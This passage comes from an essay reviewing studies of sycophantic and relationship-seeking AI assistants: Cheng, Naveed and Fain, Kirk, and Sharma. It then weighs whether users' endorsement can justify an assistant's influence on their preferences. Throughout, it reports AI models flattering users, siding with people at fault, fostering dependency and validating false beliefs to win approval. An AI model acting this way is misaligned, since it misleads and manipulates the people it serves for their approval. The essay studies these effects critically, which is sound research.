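Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model affirmed users about as often as leading commercial models.

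Participants who got the sycophantic replies rated themselves more "in the right", by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those in the sycophantic groups apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Yet the sycophantic groups rated the replies they got 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions.

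Making the AI's reply warm and human-like instead of neutral and machine-like made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Telling them that a person had written the reply made no detectable difference to these either. People trusted the supposed human more than the AI, but the AI's advice influenced them about as much.

Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who thought their adviser more objective were influenced more. This weakens the case for using ratings as evidence of good advice. People who ask whether they were in the wrong presumably want an outside view, and here they gave high ratings to advice that they mistook for one.

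#### What the comparison leaves open

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The gap between the groups could therefore come from flattery making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. This matters less for the imagined conflicts, where Reddit readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong. In the real conflicts, the researchers had only the participant's side. Some participants may have been right, and someone who keeps apologising to a partner who mistreats her could be better off apologising less. The third experiment therefore shows that a reply can change what people intend to do in their own lives, but it is weaker evidence that the change is for the worse.

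In July 2026 *Science*, which had published the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, printed a letter about them by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng credits the experiments with establishing a causal link between how developers align their models and how people behave afterwards. The blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes the letter as calling sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of the signals that reward models in training. The experiments alone don't establish that link, because Cheng and colleagues varied the models' replies, not their training, and mostly measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. The evidence that training leads to sycophantic replies comes from other research, which is mixed.

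In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that the right human comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. An adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider should agree with someone at different rates, and users often expect one assistant to fill several of these roles. Cheng and colleagues call any single human baseline "an imperfect comparison point". Strangers voting on Reddit are there to give a verdict, for example, while a good friend might wait a day before mentioning the rubbish on the tree. This makes the figures of 49% and 51% hard to interpret as amounts of *excess* agreement, but it does not affect the results of the experiments, which compared one AI reply with another.

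### An accurate assistant that people liked less

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a more complicated pattern when they included an ordinary assistant in the comparison. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its standing instructions. The ordinary version had no extra instructions, and two others were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. The objective version was instructed to stay respectful, judge claims on their merits, and hold its ground unless the user gave a good reason to change.

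Naveed and Fain first tested the models on questions from a truthfulness benchmark while a user kept pushing a different answer. They then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Another 198 people used one of the versions to get feedback on two emails they had written.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective version (five-point scale) | Discussions that changed the user's opinion | Improvement in emails (0–5 scale) |
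|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | 36.1% | 0.337 |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.64 | 37.7% | 0.285 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | 35.7% | 0.316 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | 38.9% | 0.239 |

All four versions scored 53 or 54% on general knowledge questions without pressure, so the instructions changed how readily the model gave in but not its baseline accuracy. People were least satisfied with the version that gave in least. They also rated it less respectful than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version.

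But users didn't detectably prefer the sycophantic versions to the ordinary one. A developer who went by these ratings would have rejected the objective version and would have had little reason to prefer the ordinary assistant to one that ended up with the wrong answer nine times out of ten. The ratings gave no reason, however, to make the ordinary assistant more sycophantic. It already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time on three benchmarks, where a model that ignored those views would score about 50%.

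The objective version's accuracy brought no visible benefit in either task. The share of discussions that changed someone's opinion was about the same for every version. The emails were also about equally good, even though people added more words to theirs with the objective version than with the mildly sycophantic one. One could reasonably argue that if the results are the same, people should have the assistant they like. This seems fair for short emails, because the estimates rule out a difference of more than about 0.2 points on the five-point scale.

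However, accuracy had little chance to matter in these tasks. The policy questions had no agreed answers, and people writing to a property manager about noisy neighbours were unlikely to argue with the assistant about facts. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on benchmarks and satisfaction in the discussions, so their results don't show whether users would like an assistant less in a conversation where it saved them from a mistake.

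The one difference they saw in the discussions was that people came away less confident of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. The evidence for this difference is weaker after accounting for the number of outcomes they tested. If the difference is real, it could help explain the low ratings, since losing confidence is unpleasant even when it is justified. It isn't clear that it was justified here, because people can also lose confidence in a good opinion.

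The low ratings might also have come from the objective version's tone. Naveed and Fain didn't vary tone separately from agreement, and people seem to react differently to different parts of sycophancy. In four studies, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that the part it calls excitement was associated with favourable views of an AI, while obsequiousness wasn't. The same qualities that made an AI seem warm and understanding also tended to make it sycophantic. Making an accurate assistant warmer might therefore recover some of the lost approval, but it might also bring back some of the sycophancy.

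In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge whether 40 claims were true, with the option of asking for advice on each claim in one of eight styles. People's judgements improved most when the advice gave a step-by-step explanation or a direct answer, but the style they liked best drew their attention to plausible side issues. This is weak evidence at most, because each style was used with its own five claims, so some of the difference may come from the claims.

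### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience, or finding it pleasant, from wanting it, or feeling driven to seek or continue it. People usually want what they like, but one can be strong when the other is weak. A smoker may enjoy her tenth cigarette of the day much less than her first and still find it hard to go without. Similarly, Alice might enjoy her evening conversations with an AI assistant less each month but mind more when the app is down.

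Approval ratings mostly measure how much users like an assistant. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tracked both approval and effects on users over a month in two trials with 3,534 British adults. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that strengthens a trait as more of it is added to a model's internal activity and produces the opposite trait when subtracted. With it they made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had life experiences, and expressed interest in getting closer to the user.

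In the main trial, 2,028 people each talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues chose at random which version each person used, whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the cold ones in the main trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

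| Measure | Average difference | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, no detectable difference | No detectable change in the gap |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
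| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, adjusting for intentions at the start |

The gap in engagement shrank because people gradually found the relationship-seeking AI less engaging and the cold one more engaging. Kirk and colleagues infer that the quick judgements developers usually collect for training overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour later. This supports defenders of satisfaction who would ask users later. But people still found the relationship-seeking AI more engaging after four weeks, so later ratings would have reduced its advantage without removing it.

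The researchers also looked for signs of attachment in people's behavior. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds were about twice those of people who had talked to it once. But Kirk and colleagues hadn't randomly assigned people between the two trials, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

#### How worrying the attachment is

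The attachment could be harmless, like an old friendship in which people enjoy the friend's jokes less than they once did but may miss the friend more. Kirk and colleagues thought this explanation fitted poorly because people in a deepening friendship should feel better understood over time, and these participants felt less understood. This is a reasonable argument against calling the attachment a friendship, but it doesn't show that the attachment was harmful.

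Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some of it may have been the ordinary regret people feel when any routine ends, particularly since sadness also rose with the cold AI.

People also differed in ways the averages don't show. Liking and wanting rose together for 45.2% of people and fell together for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% came to want it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign that dependency may be forming. They estimate that for every 23 people who talked to relationship-seeking AI instead of cold AI, one additional person fell into this last group. When people also discussed personal matters, the estimate was one in 11. These figures are based on trends in ratings over a single month, not on diagnoses of addiction.

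Liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, about halfway between the unmodified model and the strongest version. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the unmodified model to that peak. They suggest that training on short-term preferences may explain the increase, but the trend alone isn't enough to separate this from other changes in how companies build models.

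### Looking for benefits over time

If relationship-seeking AI made people less lonely or depressed, growing attachment to it might be a good thing. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on either score. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations. The estimated effect on social health was a gain of 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.10. A large average benefit over one month is therefore very unlikely, but a small social benefit is possible.

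People felt better right after talking to the relationship-seeking AI than after talking to the cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this gain faded over the weeks. A user who rated each conversation by her mood afterwards would have been reporting a real gain, but these gains didn't add up to better health by the end of the month.

Early ratings showed that people liked personal conversations more than political ones. But after a month, those who had talked about personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people who had talked to the AI only once. Emotional health was about the same after a month of personal conversations and 0.09 standard deviations better after a month of political ones. The researchers take this to mean that personal conversations may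 have left people without a benefit rather than directly harming them. This second comparison is weaker because it isn't randomised, and the 0.09 estimate is oddly close to the bottom of its reported range, 0.08 to 0.25.

Kirk and colleagues also cite accounts of AI companions that improve mood, reduce loneliness and help with suicidal thoughts. But *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), another randomised trial of sustained use, found no lasting benefit. Researchers also chose the AI that Kirk's participants talked to and the topics they discussed. Lonely people who look for a companion themselves might benefit more, or become more dependent.

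The evidence of lasting benefit is better when the AI corrects a false belief. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This is encouraging for using assistants as advisers, but the AI changed beliefs rather than preferences, and it did so by arguing with people.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an effect on people's relationships outside the app. Its studies compare a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without taking sides, a comparison Cheng and colleagues lacked. Two of the studies also include an AI that challenges users. If using a sycophantic AI can make dealing with other people feel like more trouble, Ruth's conclusion that human company isn't worth it looks less peculiar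 to her circumstances as a widow. User ratings of the AI would be badly suited to detect this harm, because the AI may look better to users as their friends look worse.

### Approval in real conversations

Experiments can show what causes what, but they put people in situations that researchers have arranged. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at how people used Claude in practice. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, had language models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, using a tool that summarizes conversations without showing them to researchers.

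They looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. her value judgements are not true to her own values, or
3. her actions don't fit her values.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead her to believe that the forest is worthless scrub. It could leave her understanding of the facts unchanged but subtly pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when she doesn't believe that. Or she could know the facts and what she values but, short of time, send the council a comment the assistant wrote that doesn't express her view.

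A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, or whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. For example, a man who has Claude write every message to his girlfriend could end up acting against his values, but the messages might say exactly what he means. The researchers separately counted cases with signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or saying he regretted taking Claude's advice.

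Severe potential for distortion was rare, appearing in 0.076% of conversations for false beliefs and in between 0.01% and 0.1% for value judgements and for actions. At the rate for false beliefs, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Claude usually risked distorting beliefs by validating what users already thought, and it seldom invented things outright. Signs of actual harm were rarer, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for false beliefs and 0.018% for actions, and the researchers found none for value judgements. They expect these figures to be underestimates, since people who regret something often don't come back to tell Claude.

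#### When approval fell and when it didn't

To compare potential harm with user approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher approval rate than the average rated conversation.

When there were signs that the harm had happened, approval was well below average if people had made value judgements or taken actions that weren't true to their values, but still above average if they had adopted false beliefs.

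This division makes sense if approval depends on what people notice. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, regretted it at once, and said things like "it wasn't me". Others came to believe in elaborate conspiracies, and most kept believing, even though some ended relationships or lost money as a result. A false belief feels like any other belief to the person who holds it, so they have no reason to give a thumbs-down.

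The low ratings don't show that approval protects people's values, because they were partly a product of the method. Sharma and colleagues often counted an action or judgement as untrue to someone's values partly because the person expressed regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. A man who sent messages that weren't like him and never realised it would appear only among the potential cases, where approval was high. The result supports the narrower conclusion that people withdraw their approval of influences on their actions and judgements once they recognise them as alien, but don't do the same for false beliefs they still hold.

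The comparison may also be skewed because users choose which interactions to rate, and people who ask for validation may rate generously whatever reply they get. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more independent reply. However, the pattern held across topics, so it doesn't come only from people being happier with conversations about relationships than about code.

#### Whether the preference model made it worse

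High approval would matter more if it led training to reward disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues tested this with an Anthropic preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 3,600 imaginary conversations with the help of a language model and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced 32 replies to each.

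The test used best-of-N sampling, which selects the reply that a preference model scores highest out of N. Suppose that 40% of the replies to a moral question simply tell the user what to think. If this feature doesn't affect the scores, the selected reply will have it about 40% of the time, however large N is. As N grows, that share will rise if the feature raises scores and fall if it lowers them.

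The share barely changed, so Anthropic's preference model neither amplified nor corrected the leaning that the thumbs data suggest. The result applies to one preference model and a set of unusually difficult prompts, and the model that classified the replies sometimes classified seemingly similar ones differently. Still, it shows that when users approve of such replies, a developer doesn't have to pass that preference on in full. This agrees with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that the reward for agreeing depends on whose preferences the developer collects.

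### How much of this is a change in preferences

A study can find that user approval is a poor guide to some effect on users without finding that their preferences changed. The four main studies differ a lot in this respect.

| Study | What it measured in users | Comparison | What follows about preference shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Judgements of fault, intentions to repair a conflict, ratings of the AI | An AI that criticised the user | One conversation can change intentions, but there is no evidence that the change lasts or reaches people's values |
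| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions and confidence before and after, ratings of the AI, writing quality | Four versions of one model | None of the versions changed opinions detectably more often than the others |
| Kirk and colleagues | Liking, attachment, wish for AI companionship, well-being | A cold version of the same AI, over a month | Repeated use of relationship-seeking AI can increase the wish for AI companionship |
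| Sharma and colleagues | Signs in transcripts of false beliefs and of judgements or actions untrue to the user's values | The average approval rate | Some users disowned what they had done, but nobody measured their preferences before or after |

Cheng and colleagues' results could entirely reflect changes in participants' beliefs. A woman who becomes convinced that she did nothing wrong has no reason to apologise, even if she still cares just as much about apologising for real wrongs. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so some participants may simply have had less to think about.

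Naveed and Fain's results don't rule out an effect of AI on opinions. People changed their rating of a policy in about 37% of discussions, but the study had no group that skipped the discussion, so it is unclear how many would have changed it anyway. The objective version also moved people somewhat towards disagreeing with the proposals, so rates of change can be similar even when opinions move in different directions. A user's support for a four-day week also combines beliefs about its effects with preferences about how to live.

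Kirk and colleagues provide the best evidence of a preference shift. They randomly assigned people to versions of the AI and asked how much they wanted AI companionship before and after a month of use. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. But beliefs may explain some of the change. People who had talked to relationship-seeking AI for a month scored 4.9 points higher on a scale of belief that AI systems are conscious. Someone who thinks an AI may have a mind has a new reason to want its company, and might lose that reason if she stopped thinking so. Kirk and colleagues also relied on people's reports of wanting companionship and didn't track whether they sought it out.

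None of the four studies measured a change in a person's deeper values, which the harder cases depend on. Sharma and colleagues could find people who saw that they had acted against their values. Their method would miss Alice, because she no longer holds the value that the assistant talked her out of. She has nothing to regret and would probably appear in their data as a user who gave a thumbs-up.

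All four studies also measured satisfaction with a reply, a conversation or an AI. Nobody told Cheng's participants that the model would take their side whatever they had done and then asked whether they were still glad of its advice. Some would surely have felt cheated. Others might have said that they had wanted someone on their side after a bad quarrel, but we can't tell from these studies how many.

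## Whether widespread endorsement can make a harmful influence acceptable

Suppose a developer did find out. It tells all its users how the assistant influences them and what has happened to people like them, waits a month, and learns that nine in ten are glad of the influence. Many people would say that this settles the matter, even if a doctor still thinks the influence is bad for them. They could argue like this:

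1. Competent adults have authority over their own good.
2. Nearly all of the assistant's users endorse its influence, knowing how it works and what it has done to them.
3. Nobody else has standing to overrule them.
4. The influence is therefore acceptable.

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that we should judge which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have experienced both and, if they disagree, going by the majority. This is a reason to trust users, because most of them can compare life with an assistant to life without one, and their critics often can't. Ruth, who came to prefer her assistant to human company, was married and knows what human company is like.

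People also don't approve of every influence. *Trusting Nudges* (2019) discusses surveys about nudges that Cass Sunstein and Lucia Reisch conducted in more than a dozen countries. Majorities in most countries approved of most of the nudges, such as calorie labels in chain restaurants. But most people rejected a default that would take money from taxpayers for charity unless they opted out. If people can distinguish between such influences, their approval of an assistant should carry some weight.

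The company that makes an assistant is the obvious candidate to overrule its users, but few people want it to have that power. In a survey of 51,993 Americans by Anthropic (2026), only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

This support is weaker than it looks. Mill added that people can lose the capacity for a pleasure if their lives give them no chance to use it, and that they then no longer really choose between it and other pleasures. So Ruth is a good judge only if she could still enjoy company. Sunstein and Reisch's respondents judged short descriptions of policies that hadn't already influenced their judgement. Americans who distrust AI companies don't conclude that users should have the last word. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, as did 74% of people who used AI every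 day both at work and at home. So many users would reject the claim that nobody but users has standing.

### Evidence and permission

People who defend an influence by pointing out that most users endorse it could mean that the endorsement is evidence that the influence is harmless. If nine in ten informed users are glad of it, it probably isn't doing them serious harm. Defenders could also mean that endorsement makes an influence permissible even if it is harmful, because the users have accepted the harm.

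If patients are happy after taking a painkiller for a year, that is some reason to think it is safe. If it turns out to damage their livers, their happiness is no longer much evidence of safety. The drug's maker would have to argue instead that the patients had agreed to the damage, which is a very different defence.

### What one endorsement is worth

The value of an endorsement as evidence depends on how often people would endorse the influence if it were harmful:

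strength of evidence = P(user endorses | influence is good) / P(user endorses | influence is harmful)

The table uses invented figures to compare a harmful influence that most people recognize as such with one that they approve of. In this example, the developer initially thinks the influence is equally likely to be harmful or good.

| | Most people see through the harm | The harmful influence also wins approval |
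|---|---|---|
| Users who would endorse a good influence | 90% | 90% |
| Users who would endorse a harmful influence | 30% | 85% |
| One endorsement favours "good" by | 3 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |
| Chance that the influence is good after one endorsement | 75% | 51.4% |
| One refusal favours "harmful" by | 7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

If users endorse harmful influences as well as good ones, the developer learns almost nothing from an endorsement. It learns more from a refusal, because users rarely refuse to endorse good influences. With these figures, it takes about seven endorsements to offset one refusal, so the developer should give special attention to the users who refuse.

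Which column describes real assistants probably depends on the harm. If the people who liked sycophantic advice about their quarrels had known that the model tended to take their side, many might have withdrawn their approval, and the remaining approval would have been better evidence. Informing users is therefore valuable even to a developer that cares only about what users' answers reveal. But Ruth approved after reading every message her assistant had sent, so if the change did harm her, more information about the assistant might not alter her answer.

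### A million endorsements with one cause

Large numbers of endorsements could make up for weak evidence if users' answers were independent, because the strengths of the endorsements would multiply. Ten endorsements at 3 to 1 would favour "good" by 59,049 to 1, and ten at 1.06 to 1 would favour it by about 1.8 to 1.

Users' endorsements of an assistant's influence aren't independent if one thing caused them all. If ten friends recommend a restaurant because they read the same review, their recommendations count as one. Users of an assistant talk to the same model, and its training may have taught it how to win their approval. They may also have learned about its influence from the same company-written explanation.

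Suppose about 90% of users approve of a good influence. About 85% approve of a harmful one if the assistant has become skilled at earning approval, and 30% if it hasn't. The developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a harmful influence would come with this skill. It surveys a thousand users, and 88% approve. This almost rules out a harmful assistant without the skill, so the result is about 2.5 times as likely if the influence is good as if it is harmful (1 to 0.4). The same result from ten million users would leave that ratio about the same, because the extra users don't help the developer find out whether the assistant produced their approval. A large survey could distinguish 90% from 85% only if the developer knew in advance that those were the right figures, and nobody knows them that precisely.

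Endorsements with different causes would be worth more. The developer could ask former users, people who switched to a competitor, or users' relatives. Surveys of current users miss most of these people. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users about AI in general, and other Claude-based programs sorted their answers. Of these users, 81% said that AI had taken a step towards what they most wanted from it. Anthropic points out that they were active users who had already found enough value to keep going. The figure also doesn't measure whether they approved of any influence AI had on what they wanted.

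Anthropic's survey of the general public shows how hard it is to identify Mill's experienced judges. In the survey, 56% of Americans worried about AI leaving people unable to think for themselves. The share was 46% among people who used AI daily at work and 62% among those who never did. Yet about a third of the people who weren't worried said that losing AI tomorrow would disrupt their lives significantly, compared with about a fifth of the worried. Frequent users may have learned from experience that the fear is exaggerated. Alternatively, people who never worried may use AI more, or using it may make people worry less whether or not they should. Experienced users are better judges only if the first explanation is right, and the data can't show which explanation is right because Anthropic surveyed everyone only once.

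### When endorsement might permit harm

Better surveys could make endorsement stronger evidence, but they wouldn't show that endorsement makes a harmful influence permissible. That claim is easier to test on cases where the influence is clearly harmful.

#### Huxley's contented society

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state grows people in bottles, conditions them from infancy to love the work it has chosen for them, and supplies a drug for any remaining sadness. Nearly everyone is content, but most readers still think the state has wronged these people.

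A defender can answer that most of Huxley's citizens don't understand what the state did to them. But the conditioning could also have prepared them to approve once they found out, say from a film that each of them watches at 21. Mustapha Mond, one of the novel's rulers, gave up physics for power and has read the banned books, and he still defends the system. He is closer than most of the characters to one of Mill's experienced judges.

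A better answer is that readers are reacting to other things, such as the state stunting the embryos of future menial workers and leaving people almost no other way to live. If Huxley had left these out and let citizens spend several years elsewhere before deciding whether to come back, the society would be much less objectionable, and perhaps fine. But approval was already nearly unanimous before these changes, so the amount of approval can't explain the difference.

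#### A harmed minority

An assistant with 100 million users might benefit 98% of them, who endorse its influence, and worsen an eating disorder in the other 2%. Those who benefit can accept risks for themselves, but their authority over their own good does not let them accept harm on behalf of the other two million.

We accept cars and vaccines even though they harm some people, which is a good reason not to ban every product that harms someone. But we usually justify vaccines by the size of the benefit, the precautions doctors take, and the fact that each patient took a small risk for his own sake. That justification would not extend to a vaccine that doctors knew would injure a particular patient, however popular it was with everyone else. A developer may be in the same position as those doctors if its assistant keeps notes on users that reveal who is vulnerable. It could then protect those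 people without taking much from the rest.

The harmed users may not object, as in the simulations where only 2% of users were susceptible. So even when 98% or 100% of users approve, the harmed users can be among them.

#### People who never used it

Suppose every user endorses an assistant that always takes their side in a quarrel, and they apologise less as a result. This harms their partners too. The developer never asked the partners, and the users can't give permission on their behalf.

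The defender's one good reply is that if nearly everyone uses such an assistant, nearly everyone also quarrels with people who use one, and people might accept fewer apologies in return for more support. That would be an agreement among everyone affected, including the partners. The users' approval of what the assistant does for them isn't such an agreement, because they gave it while thinking about their own side of the quarrel.

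#### An informed adult who accepts the cost

Omar wants to finish a novel. He asks an assistant to make him want to write every morning, using praise, reminders and whatever else works on him. The assistant explains what it will do and warns him that he will probably see less of his friends and enjoy his weekends less. He agrees, knowing that he can stop at any time. A year later, he has written a mediocre novel and lost some friends.

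The influence made Omar's life worse, but the assistant doesn't seem to have wronged him. Here endorsement does make a harmful influence permissible, because Omar agreed in advance to a harm that he understood and that fell mainly on him. His consent would be equally strong however many other writers asked for the same thing or refused it, so popularity doesn't make the influence any more permissible.

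### Which harms a person can waive

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished between setting back someone's interests and wronging them. Consent can prevent the wrong but not the setback. A boxer's broken nose hurts as much as anyone else's, but his opponent didn't wrong him by breaking it, because he agreed to the fight. How much consent can excuse depends on the harm.

| Harm from an assistant's influence | Can the user's consent waive it? |
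|---|---|
| Loss of her own time, money or comfort | Yes, if she knows what to expect and can stop |
| Risk to her own health or life | Often, though many people and legal systems set a limit at grave injury |
| Effects that the developer hid from her | No, though she can agree to some secrecy in advance, as patients do in a trial with placebos |
| Loss of her ability to reconsider | Doubtful |
| Harm to other people | No, only they can waive it |

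The doubt about losing the ability to reconsider comes from Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859) he defended people's right to harm themselves, but he thought the law shouldn't enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, since he would be using his freedom to give it up permanently. An influence on preferences can have a milder version of this effect. Omar remains free to stop, but if the assistant succeeds, he may no longer want to. He would be better protected if his consent expired after three months and the assistant then left him alone for a few weeks, resuming only if he asked again.

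Alice's case is different because she never agreed to be soothed. Even if she could have waived the risk to her health, her later contentment doesn't mean that she waived it at the time.

### Approval afterwards and agreement beforehand

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls explained why later approval isn't enough to justify changing someone's beliefs. He imagined two people with different religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process that could convert each to the other's view against their will. Rawls held that we may not put them through it, even if both would sincerely accept their new beliefs afterwards. If later acceptance were enough, it would justify conversion equally in either direction.

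Later approval can still matter. A person who is glad of what someone did to her may decide to forgive it, and she can consent to more of it. But when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient, the emergency and what the patient already cared about justify the operation, not the approval the surgeon expects later. Being able to make any patient grateful for any operation would not entitle a surgeon to operate on all of them.

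Agreement beforehand avoids this problem. A person can also agree to a rule before she knows how it will affect her. Alice might accept that an assistant should mention a health risk once, even to users who don't want to hear it, without knowing whether she will need the warning or just be annoyed by it.

Agreement has to be fairly specific to make an influence acceptable. Someone who accepts forty pages of terms has hardly agreed to sustained reassurance from an assistant, and someone who tells an assistant to do whatever is best for her has left all the difficult questions to the developer. But a very specific agreement would not cover influences that nobody foresaw, so people might do better to agree on general rules, and on who may revise them, before they start using an assistant.

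### Asking the public to write the rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public what rules an assistant should follow. These consultations are closer to agreement beforehand than a survey of satisfied users would be, but the people consulted can't consent for everyone else.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe an exercise that Anthropic ran with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited 1,002 American adults who had some familiarity with generative AI. Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes. The researchers sorted people into two groups with similar voting patterns, and scored each statement by what they call group-aware consensus:

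consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 95% of one group and 40% of the other like a statement, it scores 0.38. If 75% of each group like it, it scores 0.56. A statement needed a score of about 0.72, or roughly 85% support in each group, to get into the final set. *Collective Constitutional AI* presents the measure as protection against a tyranny of the majority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule.

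Both descriptions are partly right. The measure gives each large group almost a veto, but it doesn't protect a small minority scattered through both groups. A rule that suits 98% of each group and harms the rest would score 0.96, as high as the best-liked statement in the exercise.

The researchers used the public's principles to train one model and Anthropic's own principles to train another. About half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped. The models did equally well on language and maths, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. But Huang and colleagues left the model to decide between conflicting principles. Under the public's list, the model should prefer the reply that is "most friendly", and also the one that is as unbiased and objective as possible. When Alice asks about her burgers, those may be different replies, and the vote doesn't settle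 which one the model should give.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about particular replies instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible replies to each prompt. OpenAI had a model rank the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence that the public endorses the rules than it may seem, because participants didn't read the Model Spec and OpenAI chose the prompts. The model had also already been trained on human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's.

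OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes and then decided internally which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI kept its restrictions on tailored political content, despite participants' substantial support for loosening them, because it feared large-scale targeting of individuals. OpenAI says the study showed what individuals preferred for each prompt, not necessarily taking into account wider effects such as political persuasion at scale. This is a sensible reason to overrule a majority, because someone who would like a political message written for her isn't thinking about an election in which everyone gets one. But overruling a majority leaves the decision with one of the companies that so few Americans trust to make it. OpenAI also didn't go back to the participants to check whether its final proposals matched what they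 had meant.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis by OpenAI researchers, shows what a developer loses by combining people's endorsements. It uses reasons that participants in the same study gave. They rated criteria for what a reply should do or avoid from −10 to 10, and could write their own. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Another was to explain the relevant Islamic context, and a third was to point out the drawbacks for women.

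The researchers also made a shorter list of up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt, which they acknowledge often reflects the dominant views among the participants. When they then used the criteria to score new replies, the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons, but matched an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Criteria drawn from a crowd can therefore predict its combined ranking quite well but many of its members' choices poorly. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that a higher score "is not always better", because what the crowd wants may conflict with principles such as safety.

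### What people say about being influenced

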